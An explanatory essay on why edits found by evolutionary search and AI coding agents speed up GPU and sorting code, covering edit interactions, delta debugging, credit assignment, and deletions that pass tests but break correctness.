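Liou, Awan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Power of Evolutionary Computation for GPU Code Optimization*, used evolutionary search to speed up two scientific programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). One compares DNA sequences, and the other simulates the spread of the coronavirus through a lung. They traced the important edits back to the source code and could explain why most of them helped. One edit they could not explain duplicates a write to memory that no later code reads. It made the code run 1 percent faster on NVIDIA's P100 GPU, although the extra work should have slowed it slightly.

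An unread write can affect speed because of how a GPU handles waits for memory. The GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, and all the threads in a warp normally carry out the same instruction at the same time. When one warp has to wait for memory, the GPU switches to another. An extra write can change when a warp waits, and therefore which warp runs next and which requests reach memory together. Another edit only changed which thread performed a write that had become useless, yet it gained as much speed as deleting the write would have. Liou and colleagues suspect that this kind of effect is the reason.

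Other explanations are possible. The search edited an intermediate form of the code, which other software then translated into the GPU's own instructions. The duplicated write may have changed which registers that software chose, much as a duplicated expression does in IDO. It may also have moved later instructions to better addresses.

Alternatively, the write itself may have contributed nothing, and the gain may have come from how the added line shifted the rest of the code. A gain of 1 percent is smaller than the median effect of link order on either of the processors that Mytkowicz and colleagues tested. Those were CPUs, so the percentages do not carry over directly to a GPU, but layout could matter there too because GPUs also have caches. Liou and colleagues removed one source of variation by keeping the GPU's clock frequency constant, but they ran the program in the layout that the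 search had produced. Repeated runs of one layout cannot separate the effect of a line from the effect of moving the lines around it.

Selection adds to the doubt, because an optimiser that keeps whatever scores best will tend to collect edits that help only by changing the layout. The best version of the DNA program contained 1,394 edits, and the analysis excluded those worth less than 1 percent. Suppose that 1,000 edits affect speed only through the layout, each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.4 percent. About six would appear to gain 1 percent or more, so an analyst who examines only the survivors will find some that make no sense.

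Even an effect this small can be confirmed. Mytkowicz and colleagues combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes, ran perlbench three times in each of the 484 combinations, and found that O3 made it 0.7 percent faster, give or take 0.3. A similar experiment on the GPU program would compare versions with and without the write in many different layouts. If the average gain stayed near 1 percent, the write would be the cause. If it disappeared, the original gain would have come from one particular arrangement of the code, and the next unrelated edit might remove it.

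A more specific test would replace the write with an instruction of the same size that does nothing. If the program stayed just as fast, the cause would be the addresses and not the memory traffic. Like fixing the start of the stack, this test changes one suspected cause and leaves the others alone as far as possible.

Liou and colleagues suggest that when an edit like this makes no sense to programmers, they might remove it or design new tests for it. Here, removing it would reduce the speed by at most about 1 percent, and later readers would not have to work out why it is there.

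### Multiplying by one

Code can also run, produce a value that the program uses, and still not affect the result. *AVO*, by Chen, Ye and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA (2026), describes a case with a much larger gain and a known mechanism. The team replaced the random edits of evolutionary search with a coding agent that used the language model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent spent seven days rewriting a kernel, a small and heavily used routine that runs on a GPU. This kernel computes attention, the central operation in large language models. The agent explored more than 500 ideas and produced 40 successive versions.

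Attention is a weighted average. Each item in a text has a value and a score *s*, and the weight of the value is e^*s*. These weights can become too large for the computer's number format, so the kernel subtracts the largest score, *m*, from every score. This divides every weight by the same amount and leaves the average unchanged. But the kernel works through the text in blocks, so *m* is only the largest score so far. When a later block contains a larger score, *m′*, the kernel has to correct its running total by multiplying it by e^(*m* − *m′*).

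For example, suppose the largest score in the first block is 5. If the largest score in the second block is 8, the kernel multiplies the total by e^(5 − 8), or about 0.05. If it is 4, the maximum stays at 5 and the total needs no correction.

Version 19 of the kernel skipped the multiplication when no thread in the warp needed it. Version 20 always multiplies, and uses 1.0 as the factor when there is nothing to correct. In simplified form:

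```
version 19:   if any thread in the warp needs a correction:
                  total = total * factor

version 20:   f = factor if this thread needs a correction, otherwise 1.0
              total = total * f
```

Both versions compute the same total. Version 19 looks more efficient because it avoids useless arithmetic. A programmer who noticed that version 20 often multiplies by one might well add a test to skip the work, recreating version 19.

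The test takes longer than the multiplication it avoids. On every pass through the loop, the warp has to combine the answers from all its threads before it can continue, even when no thread needs a correction. The multiplication requires no such coordination. Choosing between `factor` and 1.0 does not need a branch, because the GPU has an instruction that selects one of two values while every thread continues along the same path.

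Suppose that agreeing on the branch takes 20 cycles, the multiplication takes 4, and one pass in ten needs a correction. Version 19 then averages 20 + 0.1 × 4 = 20.4 cycles per pass, and version 20 takes 4. Skipping nine multiplications out of ten saves version 19 an average of 3.6 cycles per pass, but deciding whether to skip takes 20.

Removing the branch also allowed a lighter memory fence. Memory fences are instructions that control the order in which reads and writes take effect, and this kernel needs them because different warps do different jobs and pass data to one another through memory. Version 19 used a fence that made the threads wait for earlier memory operations to finish. In version 20 all the threads follow the same path and are sure to come back together before the next synchronisation point, so the kernel can safely use a fence that keeps the operations in order without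 making the threads wait.

Together, the two changes made the kernel 8.1 percent faster for non-causal attention, in which each item in the text can draw on all the others. This was the largest gain from any single optimisation in the run. For causal attention, in which each item can draw only on itself and earlier items, the gain was 1.6 percent. The published comparison is between the complete versions 19 and 20, so it does not separate the effect of the multiplication from that of the lighter fence.

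Chen, Ye and colleagues attribute the difference between the two settings to masking. In causal attention, the kernel masks later items and keeps the old branch for blocks that contain masked items. This explains why the causal gain is smaller, but perhaps not why it is only a fifth as large. A text of 4,096 items in blocks of 128 has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of blocks, of which 496 contain no masked items, 496 are completely masked, and 32 lie on the boundary. If the kernel skips the completely masked pairs, 94 percent of the remaining pairs can use the new path. Even if it processes all the pairs, the share is 48 percent. Something else in the causal kernel probably limits the gain as well.

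The GPU study by Liou and colleagues also found a cluster of edits that made the DNA program about 15 percent faster by sending every thread through a slower kind of memory. This may have helped because the threads in a warp no longer had to wait for one another at a branch. An accident of layout is a less likely explanation here than for the 1 percent write, because the gain is several times larger and there is a specific reason to expect it.

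Register use, which mattered in matching decompilation only for producing identical bytes, also affected speed in a later step of the NVIDIA run. The GPU has a fixed supply of registers to divide among the warps. Version 32 gave 192 to each warp that computed weights, 80 to each warp that corrected the totals, and 48 to each of the rest. The correcting warps were running out and had to move some values to slower memory. Version 33 changed the three numbers to 184, 88 and 56, which had no effect on the result but made non-causal attention 2.1 percent faster. The extra registers helped because version 30 had let the correcting warps work at the same time as a large matrix multiplication, so their delays held up the whole kernel.

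## Why is removing parts one at a time not enough to find what matters?

Removing one part at a time measures what that part contributes while all the others are in place. The part may contribute more, less or nothing when some of the others are missing. For example, the new division of registers in version 33 of NVIDIA's kernel might have gained nothing without the change in version 30.

Geneticists call this kind of dependence epistasis, and Liou and colleagues use the word for edits to programs. For two edits, a and b, let f(ab) be the program's score with both edits, f(a) and f(b) its scores with only one of them, and f(none) the score of the original. Then:

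```
epistasis = f(ab) − f(a) − f(b) + f(none)
```

The same quantity can be written as (f(ab) − f(b)) − (f(a) − f(none)). This is the gain from adding a when b is already there, minus the gain from adding a to the original program. If the edits don't interact, the two gains are equal and the epistasis is zero.

### Backups and partners

Suppose a program faces 100 tests, and two of its parts, a and b, affect how many it passes. Here are two ways they might interact:

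| Parts present | Tests passed if a and b are backups | Tests passed if a and b are partners |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 |
| Only a | 100 | 60 |
| Only b | 100 | 60 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |
| Epistasis | 100 − 100 − 100 + 60 = −40 | 100 − 60 − 60 + 60 = +40 |

Suppose a program has two separate checks that catch the same bad inputs, so each backs up the other. An experimenter who removes the first check, sees no change, puts it back and then removes the second will again see no change. Both checks look useless, but deleting both would make 40 tests fail.

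A more careful experimenter keeps each useless part out while testing the next. If a is removed first, b turns out to be needed, and vice versa. The program still passes every test either way, but which part looks redundant depends only on the order of removal. Thompson's clamping search removed cells cumulatively, in random order, which is another reason why comparing several runs was useful.

When two parts are partners, meaning they work only together, removing either one makes the program pass 40 fewer tests, so ablation correctly shows that both are needed. But it overstates their value, because the two losses add up to 80 and the pair adds only 40 passes. The reverse experiment, adding each edit separately to the original program, is misleading here because neither edit does anything alone.

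Removing parts one at a time can miss two parts that back each other up. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* describes a short C program that crashed version 2.95.2 of the GCC compiler when optimisation was on. GCC's documentation listed 31 options for adjusting the optimisation, and switching them all on prevented the crash. Either of two options, `-ffast-math` and `-fforce-addr`, was enough to prevent it. Switching off any single option would have left at least one of these two on, so testing the options one at a time would have suggested that none of the 31 mattered. Some trained neural networks also contain parts that back each other up.

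In automatic bug repair, some edits work only in combination. Renzullo, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Neutrality and Epistasis in Program Space*, made random edits to C programs and checked whether pairs of edits fixed bugs that the original tests had missed. For `look`, a small Unix program that finds lines in a file with a given beginning, 9 percent of the repairs came from edits that worked only through their interaction. Across all the programs the figure was 4.63 percent, but these interactions accounted for 62.5 percent of the unique repairs.

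The percentages probably differ so much because an edit that fixes a bug alone also fixes it alongside any harmless second edit, so the same repair is counted many times. Suppose 50 repaired programs each contain one of three edits that fix the bug alone, plus a harmless edit, and five more programs each contain a different pair of edits that fix it only in combination. Interactions then account for 5 of the 55 repaired programs, or 9 percent, but 5 of the 8 different repairs, or 62.5 percent. Someone who tested every edit separately would find three repairs and miss five.

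### Delta debugging

Zeller found the two GCC options with delta debugging, a method for cutting a long list down to the items that matter. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, present it as a way to shrink an input that crashes a program, but the items can equally be edits and the test can be whether a program keeps its speed. The method works as follows:

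1. Divide the list into two chunks and test each chunk by itself. If one is enough, discard the rest and start again with that chunk.
2. Otherwise, test the list without each chunk in turn. If the list still passes without a chunk, discard the chunk.
3. If no chunk can go, divide the list into smaller chunks and repeat. Stop when every chunk is a single item and none can go.

Suppose there are eight edits, and a speedup needs edits 1, 7 and 8. No half or quarter of the list is enough on its own, but the method can remove edits 3 and 4, and then 5 and 6, without losing the speedup. Finally it tries single edits and drops edit 2. This takes 19 tests, while there are 256 possible combinations.

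A list of n items takes n² + 3n tests in the worst case. If a single item is responsible and every list that includes it passes, about 2 log₂ n tests are enough. For 1,394 edits, that ranges from about 21 tests to 1.9 million.

Removing whole chunks also helps when parts of a program back each other up. One of Zeller's test cases was an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when a user printed it. Delta debugging took 57 tests to reduce the page to one line containing a `<SELECT>` tag (the code for a menu). The page had several such tags, and printing one was enough to cause the crash. Deleting one line at a time, and restoring it before deleting the next, would not have identified any line as the cause.

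However, the method returned only one of the tags. Similarly, its first run on the GCC options returned only `-ffast-math`, although another option would also work. Zeller found that option, `-fforce-addr`, by removing `-ffast-math` from the list and running the method again. A test of the remaining 29 options then showed that there wasn't a third.

Delta debugging produces a 1-minimal set, which means that no single item can be dropped from it, but it may not be the smallest set that works. Suppose edit a produces a speedup alone, and edits b and c produce the same speedup only together. If the method discards a first, it ends with b and c. It can't drop either of them without losing the speedup, and it does not go back to try a.

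Removing parts one at a time can also miss a smaller working set within the result. Suppose one edit adds 1 to the position that a program reads from, and another subtracts 1 just before the read. Removing either edit makes the program read the wrong element, so both look essential, but removing both does no harm. If the program scores 100 with both edits or neither, and 0 with only one, the epistasis is 100 − 0 − 0 + 100 = +200. One-at-a-time testing can therefore make useless parts look needed, as well as making needed parts look useless. Delta debugging would find the pair only if it removed both edits in one chunk, which is more likely if they are close together in the list.

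*Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) lists the assumption of monotonicity, which means that if a set of items does not produce the effect, no part of that set does either. This assumption rules out cancelling pairs. It also ensures that a 1-minimal set contains no smaller set that works, because any smaller set would lie inside one that has already failed. A smaller working set may still exist elsewhere, like edit a in the earlier example. *WDD* (2024) notes that finding the smallest working set overall is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

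Schulte and colleagues used delta debugging for the clean-up step in their energy experiments. They split the best program's changes into single-line insertions and deletions, and kept a 1-minimal set with respect to the score. The programs typically did better on additional tests after the clean-up, presumably because it removed edits to code that the search's own tests never ran.

Minimising a set of edits shows only which ones affect the score. The score here was an estimate of energy use. For bodytrack, a program that follows people in video, 19,656 edits remained after minimisation on the AMD machine because they were needed to keep the estimate low. However, a meter at the wall socket measured no energy saving on the workload used in the search.

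### From 1,394 edits to 17

The most detailed analysis of interacting edits concerns ADEPT-V1, the DNA program that Liou and colleagues optimised. An expert had already tuned this version by hand, and the evolutionary search made it another 28.9 percent faster on the P100 GPU. The program had 1,707 instructions in the intermediate form that the search worked on. The best variant contained 1,394 edits and still aligned all 30,000 pairs of test sequences correctly. This many edits can accumulate because random edits are often harmless. *GEVO* (Liou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier findings that 20 to 40 percent of them have no observable effect, even in code that the tests run.

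The analysis first filtered the list of edits in a single pass. It timed the program with and without each edit, and permanently dropped any edit that made a difference of less than 1 percent before testing the next one. This left 17 edits, and the speedup fell only from 28.9 to 28 percent.

The filter removes edits cumulatively, so when two edits back each other up, it keeps one of them. Liou and colleagues mention the case where either of two edits can enable a third, so one of the two can be removed. The order of the list determines which one is removed, so a different order might have left a somewhat different set of 17 edits.

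Like Thompson's clamping program, a filter with a 1 percent threshold could discard many small gains that add up to a large one. Comparing the totals, 28.9 and 28 percent, rules this out.

Liou and colleagues next separated the independent edits from the interacting ones. They applied each of the 17 edits alone to the original program, and also removed each one from the full set. If either change broke the program, they counted the edit as interacting. Otherwise, they compared the gain from adding the edit with the loss from removing it, and counted it as independent if the two were about equal. This comparison uses the epistasis formula again, with b standing for all the other edits together.

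They compared percentages, which matters for running times. Suppose two unrelated edits each shorten a program's running time by 10 percent. Either edit alone cuts the time from 100 milliseconds to 90, and both together cut it to 81. In milliseconds, each edit saves 10 alone but only 9 after the other, so the formula gives an epistasis of 81 − 90 − 90 + 100 = 1. In percentages, each edit saves 10 percent whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction.

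Five edits were independent and contributed 7 percent, while the other twelve contributed 17 percent. These figures don't add up to the overall 28 percent, which is an increase in speed. They may instead be reductions in running time, which is what the formulas for this step calculate. Cutting the time by 7 percent and then by 17 percent leaves 0.93 × 0.83 = 0.77 of it, which would make the program about 30 percent faster. Rounding could account for the remaining difference.

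Comparing an edit with all the others at once can miss interactions. An edit that helps one other edit and hinders another equally would show no overall interaction and appear independent. Liou and colleagues ran every possible combination of the twelve edits that did show an overall interaction to find out which depended on which.

### Four edits that depend on one another

Testing the edits in combination revealed two separate clusters, one of edits 0 and 11 and the other of edits 5, 6, 8 and 10. The second cluster produced about 15 of the 17 percentage points gained from interacting edits, or 88 percent.

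To compare two DNA sequences, ADEPT fills in a table of scores. Each thread computes one column, and to do so it needs two values, E and H, from the thread on its left. The original code has three ways of passing them on:

- Threads in the same warp exchange values directly between their registers.
- This doesn't work across the boundary between two warps, so the last thread of each warp writes its values to a small array in shared memory, where the first thread of the next warp reads them. This array has one slot per warp.
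- Late in the calculation, when a counter called `diag` reaches `maxSize`, threads switch to a larger shared array with one slot per thread.

The four edits change the conditions that decide which of these routes the threads use:

| Edit | What the condition controls | Before | After | Found in generation | Applied alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Which threads write to the larger array, and when | `diag >= maxSize` | `tID < minSize` | First of the four | Works |
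| 8 | When a thread reads E from the larger array | `diag >= maxSize` | `is_valid[tID]` | 47 | Fails |
| 10 | When a thread reads H from the larger array | `diag >= maxSize` | `is_valid[tID]` | 213 | Fails |
| 5 | Which thread in a warp writes to the small array | `laneId == 31` | `laneId == 0` | 221 | Fails |

Edit 6 makes the threads write their values to the larger array from the start. In the simplified code that Liou and colleagues print, nothing reads these early values unless edit 8 or 10 is also present, so edit 6 by itself only adds useless writes.

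Edits 8 and 10 make the threads always read from the larger array. The conditions they change are inside a block that runs only if `is_valid[tID]` is true, so the new test always succeeds, like a second `if (n > 0)` inside the first. The code for the other two routes never runs. Without edit 6, the threads would read unfilled slots and the alignments would be wrong. With all three edits, the program is faster, probably because it avoids waits at branches.

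In the original program, the last thread of a warp (number 31, counting from 0) has to write to the small array because the next warp needs that thread's values. Edit 5 makes thread 0 write instead, which puts the wrong values in the array. This is harmless once edits 8 and 10 have stopped the program from reading the array. Edits 8 and 10 in turn depend on edit 6, so edit 5 works only with all three.

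By then the whole block that writes to the small array is useless, and a programmer would delete it. Edit 5 gains just as much speed by keeping the block and having thread 0 do the writing instead of thread 31. The speedup seems to come only from thread 31 no longer writing, not from the choice of thread 0. Edit 5 also shows that an edit can matter even when the code it leaves behind does not, since undoing the edit makes the program slower but deleting the block does no harm.

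Because of these dependencies, only six of the 16 possible combinations of the four edits work: no edits, edit 6 alone, edit 6 with 8, edit 6 with 10, edit 6 with both, and all four. Undoing a single edit in the finished program breaks it if the edit is 6, 8 or 10, and slows it down if the edit is 5. Adding a single edit to the original program breaks it if the edit is 5, 8 or 10, but not if it is 6. Neither experiment shows that edits 8 and 10 don't need each other, or that edit 5 needs the other three.

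The cluster took a long time to assemble, with 166 generations between edits 8 and 10. Liou and colleagues ran the search ten times. The speedups ranged from 10 to 33 percent, partly because some runs completed more of these clusters than others. The least successful run found edits 6 and 10 but never 8 or 5.

Liou and colleagues found no important interactions of this kind in the lung simulation or in ADEPT-V0, the DNA program before the expert tuned it. They suggest that the tuned code may have offered more opportunities for such interactions. That fits the cluster above, which works by switching between routes the expert had added.

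### The cost of testing every combination

Each edit can be present or absent, so n edits have 2ⁿ combinations. If one test takes a minute, the cost grows like this:

| Edits | Combinations | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 minutes |
| 12 | 4,096 | Just under 3 days |
| 17 | 131,072 | 3 months |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 years |
| 1,394 | About 10⁴¹⁹ | Impossible |

Liou and colleagues expect exhaustive testing to become impractical beyond about twenty edits. They could use it only because the filter, which works one edit at a time, had already removed 1,377 edits. Their analysis therefore explains one compact version of the program thoroughly but can't reveal combinations of the discarded edits that might have worked as well.

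Testing only pairs takes few tests for a short list, since 12 edits form 66 pairs. But all 1,394 edits form 970,921 pairs, nearly as many as the possible combinations of 20 edits. Testing pairs would also miss edit 5, which fails when paired with any other edit.

### Dividing the credit in AI-written code

When a language model writes the edits, there is usually a record of every version. The simplest way to assign credit is to measure how much the score rose when each change was added, which is how NVIDIA's team reported the gains in its attention kernel. But the credit each change gets depends on the order in which the changes were added. In the partners example, whichever edit came second would get credit for all 40 tests.

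The record can also be hard to interpret because a line may be deleted and later added back, with different code around it each time. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected 121 runs in which language models repeatedly rewrote programs for mathematical and competitive programming tasks. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the added lines were exact copies of lines deleted from the same lineage, usually about five steps earlier.

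One way to remove the effect of order is to average each part's contribution over all possible orders. This average is the part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. For two parts, a and b, the value of a is the average of the gain from adding it first, f(a) − f(none), and the gain from adding it second, f(ab) − f(b). *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) applies this to language models that write worse code after researchers edit the models. It divides the drop in success between programs that no longer compile and programs that compile but give wrong answers.

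Shapley values always add up to the total gain, but they don't show how the parts interact. In both the backups example and the partners example, a and b are each worth the average of 40 and 0, or 20 tests, so the values alone don't show whether it is safe to remove one of them. Calculating exact values for twelve edits would also require a score for all 4,096 combinations, including those that crash or give wrong answers and so have no meaningful speed.

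Other studies look at types of change instead of individual edits. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write faster GPU code, with an average speedup of 3.12 times on 250 tasks. To find out which techniques the model used, the researchers had GPT-4o extract and count technical terms from the optimised code. The ten most common include "memory access optimization" and "memory coalescing", although the first is defined to include the second. The counts show how often the model uses a technique, but a common technique may contribute nothing to the speed.

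Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort every edit into nine types. The most common type was tuning, which means changing numerical constants, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits that brought in an external software library as for other edits, and 1.55 times as high for edits that changed the program's overall design. The library figure is the least certain, because it rests on 104 edits and libraries were the only type for which the model's labels failed a check against a human's. Two-thirds of the edits had more than one label, so a successful edit often counts in favor of several types.

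Pelleriti and colleagues tested more directly how much of the gain came from the constants alone. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs on the mathematical tasks, left their structure unchanged, and searched for better constants with a standard optimisation method, using 24 trials per program. This improved 22 of the 36. In 15 cases they compared the retuned program with the best program from the whole run, and in 13 of those it was at least as good. On one geometry task, the full run reached a score of 0.521, while a retuned intermediate program scored 0.886.

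Constants can distort an ablation. A search tunes them to suit the whole program, so after a component is removed, the others still have settings chosen to work with it. Some of the resulting loss may come from those settings rather than from the missing component. Retuning after each removal would separate the two effects, but with 24 trials per combination, testing every combination of twelve edits would take 98,304 runs instead of 4,096.

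## When an optimiser deletes code that looks redundant, is the program still correct?

An optimiser permanently deletes code if the program scores better without it, but the score reflects only the inputs in the tests. The deletion is correct only if the code made no difference on any input the program might receive.

### A boundary check that the small tests did not need

SIMCoV, the lung simulation that Liou and colleagues optimised, divides a slice of lung tissue into a grid of points. At each step, every point collects inflammatory signals from its neighbours. A point on the edge has no neighbour on one side, so the program checks whether each neighbour lies inside the grid before reading its value.

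On a grid of 100 by 100 points, only 396 of the 10,000 points are on the edge. The boundary check always gives the same answer for the rest, yet 31 percent of the instructions in this kernel dealt with the boundary. The evolutionary search removed several of these checks, and that change alone made the program 20 percent faster.

The search scored each variant on a 100 by 100 grid over 2,500 steps, and the version without the check passed. When Liou and colleagues ran that version on a 2,500 by 2,500 grid, it crashed because it tried to read memory outside the grid.

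The fault probably went unnoticed on the small grid for several reasons. Programs usually store a grid as one long list, row after row. If each row has 100 points, point 4,200 starts a new row, and subtracting one to find its left neighbour gives point 4,199, at the far right of the row above. The program reads the wrong value, but from a valid address. Only the top and bottom rows lead to addresses outside the list, and computers allocate memory in large blocks, so the addresses just beyond a small list often belong to the same program.

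The wrong values also had to pass a comparison with the original program's output, which allowed some deviation because the simulation is partly random even with a fixed random seed. For example, when two immune cells try to move to the same point, the GPU's scheduling determines which one gets there. If few signals had reached the edge after 2,500 steps, the errors there would have been small.

Liou and colleagues repaired the program by hand, surrounding the grid with a border of extra points fixed at zero. The program can then read the neighbours of an edge point without a check, and the zeros add nothing to the result. For the large grid, a border one point wide increases the number of points by only 0.16 percent. The repaired program kept a 14 percent speedup. The search had found a slow piece of code, but a person had to work out what it was for and find a faster way to do the same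 thing.

A similar deletion sped up ADEPT-V0, the DNA program before an expert tuned it. The search removed code that set an area of shared memory to its starting values, which made the program more than thirty times faster. In the original, every thread initialised the same area, so the threads kept delaying one another. The human expert had removed this code too. Liou and colleagues write that the program can apparently ignore the initialisation, but also that the initialisation is required and only its implementation is inefficient, so it is not entirely clear whether the program needs the starting values. If some input did need them, the result would depend on what was already in the memory.

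### A synchronisation call that nobody can clear

In ADEPT-V1, the hand-tuned DNA program, a thread must read its neighbour's register only after the neighbour has written the new value there. This was easier to guarantee on older GPUs because the threads of a warp ran in step. NVIDIA's Volta GPUs, which include the V100, can split a warp into groups and run them at different times.

Before such an exchange, a program can use either `activemask` or `ballot_sync` to find out which threads in the warp are active. NVIDIA's programming guide specifies `ballot_sync` if the exchange is inside a conditional branch on a Volta GPU, because this function also makes the threads wait for one another. ADEPT's developers had used both functions, so one of the two calls looks redundant.

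The search deleted the call to `ballot_sync`. This made the program 4 percent faster on the V100 but no faster on the older P100, which supports the idea that the call makes threads wait only on the newer chip. The edited program breaks the rule in the guide but passed every test. Liou and colleagues could not say when the deletion is safe, because NVIDIA has not published how the V100's scheduler works.

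A fault of this kind would depend on timing as well as on the input, so the same pair of sequences might be aligned correctly a thousand times and then incorrectly. Suppose the tests included all 4.6 million sequence pairs that Liou and colleagues had set aside for final validation, and that faults occur at random. A run with no faults would then rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a fault rate above about 1 in 1.5 million, but a job with a billion alignments could still contain about 650 wrong ones. Even this limit would apply only to the hardware and software used in the test, since a new driver could schedule the threads differently. A formal proof would also depend on the scheduler, because it would need a description of what the scheduler may do.

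### The move that AlphaDev left out

A deletion is easier to check when the program is small enough to test on every possible case. In 2023 the AI company DeepMind published routines for sorting three to eight numbers, which its system AlphaDev had produced by reinforcement learning. Larger sorting programs split a long list into short pieces and call such routines repeatedly. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as a single-player game. In each turn, AlphaDev adds one machine instruction to a program, and its score depends on whether the program sorts its test inputs and on how short or fast the program is.

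The best human-designed routine for sorting three numbers took 18 instructions, and AlphaDev found one with 17. AlphaDev built its programs from scratch rather than deleting an instruction from the human version, but a programmer comparing the two would see a missing line. Mankowitz and Michi (2023) write in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* that the omission "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut".

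The building block of these routines is the compare-and-swap, which puts two numbers in order. On an x86 processor it takes four instructions. To put `y` and `z` in order, using a spare register `t`:

```
t = y
compare z with y
if z < y:   t = z
if z < y:   z = y
```

Afterwards `t` holds the smaller number and `z` the larger. The last two lines are conditional moves, which copy a value only if the comparison had a certain result. The processor runs them without a branch, so it has nothing to predict. The first line is an ordinary move that makes a spare copy of one number, which could otherwise be lost when a conditional move overwrites its register.

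Three compare-and-swaps can sort three numbers, `a`, `b` and `c`. Justine Tunney (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, gives a complete routine that works as follows, with the first two compare-and-swaps shortened here:

```
lo  = smaller of b and c
hi  = larger of b and c

mid = smaller of a and hi
top = larger of a and hi

a = mid                        <- the unnecessary move
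compare mid with lo
if mid >= lo:   a = lo
if mid <  lo:   mid = lo

result: a, mid, top
```

The marked line copies `mid` into `a`. If `mid` is at least as large as `lo`, a later line overwrites `a`, so the copy has no effect. If `mid` is smaller than `lo`, it must be `a`, because `mid` is either `a` or `hi`, and the first comparison ensures that `hi` isn't smaller than `lo`. The line then copies a number into a register that already holds it.

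Mankowitz and colleagues express the same argument with minimums. The original routine computes its first output as min(A, B, C). An earlier step ensures that B ≤ C, so min(A, B) gives the same result. They found a similar simplification in the routine for eight numbers, where one output uses min(A, C, D). D is never smaller than min(A, C) at that point, so the routine can leave D out.

Unlike most of the cases so far, the move looks needed but is redundant. Tunney remarks that it is no surprise this went unnoticed for so long. A compiler would not normally find it either. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) points out that the usual methods for removing copies are not enough, because the compiler would have to reason about which number is the smallest.

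### What the shorter version depends on

The deletion makes the end of the routine depend on its beginning. Tunney's page also contains a fragment, translated from DeepMind's published pseudo-assembly, that leaves out the first comparison. Given 3, 1, 2, it returned 2, 1, 3. Tunney worked out the reason from the code that DeepMind had contributed to LLVM's C++ library. According to a comment there, the second and third items must already be in order.

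The fragment is a mirror image of the end of the full routine, so it needs the second number to be at least as large as the third:

```
low  = smaller of a and c
high = larger of a and c
                               <- the full version has "a = high" here
if b > high:   a = b
if b > high:   b = high

result: low, b, a
```

For the input 3, 1, 2, `low` is 2 and `high` is 3. The second number, 1, is not larger than 3, so nothing moves and the result is 2, 1, 3. This input breaks the fragment's assumption because 1 is smaller than 2.

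The fragment has a second fault, which appears even when the assumption holds. For the input 1, 2, 2, `low` is 1 and `high` is 2. The second number equals `high` but is not larger, so both conditional moves do nothing. The last output is still the original `a`, so the result is 1, 2, 1, which is missing one of the 2s.

| Version of the fragment | Result for 3, 1, 2 | Result for 1, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
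| As printed | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 1 |
| With the missing move restored | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 2 |
| With ≥ in place of > | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 2 |
| With the second and third numbers put in order first, larger one first | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 1 |

Either of two changes repairs the second fault. Restoring the move works because `a` then starts as `high`, the right answer in a tie. Changing "greater" to "greater or equal" also works, because a tie then triggers the conditional moves.

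The full routine on Tunney's page uses the condition `mid >= lo` and sorts lists with equal numbers correctly without the move. If the condition were `mid > lo`, the routine would still sort every list of three different numbers, but it would turn 3, 1, 1 into 3, 1, 3.

The complete programs from DeepMind do not have this fault. Mankowitz and colleagues explain in the supplement to their paper that AlphaDev's tests for short lists covered every possible order, including ties. One of the 17-instruction programs printed there avoids the fault by comparing `lo` with the original `a` instead of with `mid`. The C++ version in LLVM chooses between two values at each step, so it always assigns one, and a tie selects the second. For 3, 1, 1 it gives 1, 1, 3.

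Ties matter here because the fault in the fragment replaces one number with a copy of another. This is more serious than a change in the order of two equal integers, which makes no difference. When a contributor proposed changes to this part of the library, the reviewer Klauser (2024), in *Refactor `__cond_swap` and `__partially_sorted_swap`*, reasonably replied that nobody particularly cared about the order of objects that are identical bit for bit.

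### Which tests are enough

Three numbers can be in 13 orders: six with no ties, six with one tied pair, and one with all three equal. AlphaDev's sorting programs contain no constants and only compare and copy their inputs, so they treat 3, 1, 1 and 90, 7, 7 the same way. Passing a test on one example of each order therefore proves that a program sorts every list of three numbers correctly.

The number of orders grows quickly with the length of the list, so it is tempting to test only some of them:

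| Numbers to sort | Lists of zeros and ones | Orders without ties | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 | 75 |
| 6 | 64 | 720 | 4,683 |
| 8 | 256 | 40,320 | 545,835 |

Ullrich and Hack tested their sorting routines only on lists without ties. They argue that this is sufficient because the order of equal elements does not matter. The routine with `mid > lo` is a counterexample. It uses only instructions they allow and correctly sorts all six orderings of three distinct numbers, but it fails on 3, 1, 1. Apart from loading and storing the numbers, it has 11 instructions, the shortest possible length under their rules. Their search collected all 5,602 routines of that length that passed the test, so this one or an equivalent should be among them. The example they print in full does handle ties correctly.

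The other shortcut is to test only lists of zeros and ones. This is enough for any program made entirely of compare-and-swaps, by a theorem called the zero-one principle. The principle can fail when a program separates the comparison from the moves, as AlphaDev's programs do. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of four zeros and ones but fails to sort 4, 3, 2, 1. To use the shorter test for lists of six to eight numbers, they restricted where conditional moves may appear and proved that the principle holds for the remaining programs.

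The two shortcuts miss different faults. Lists of zeros and ones contain many repeated values, so testing on them would have exposed the fault in the routine with `mid > lo`, which turns 1, 0, 0 into 1, 0, 1.

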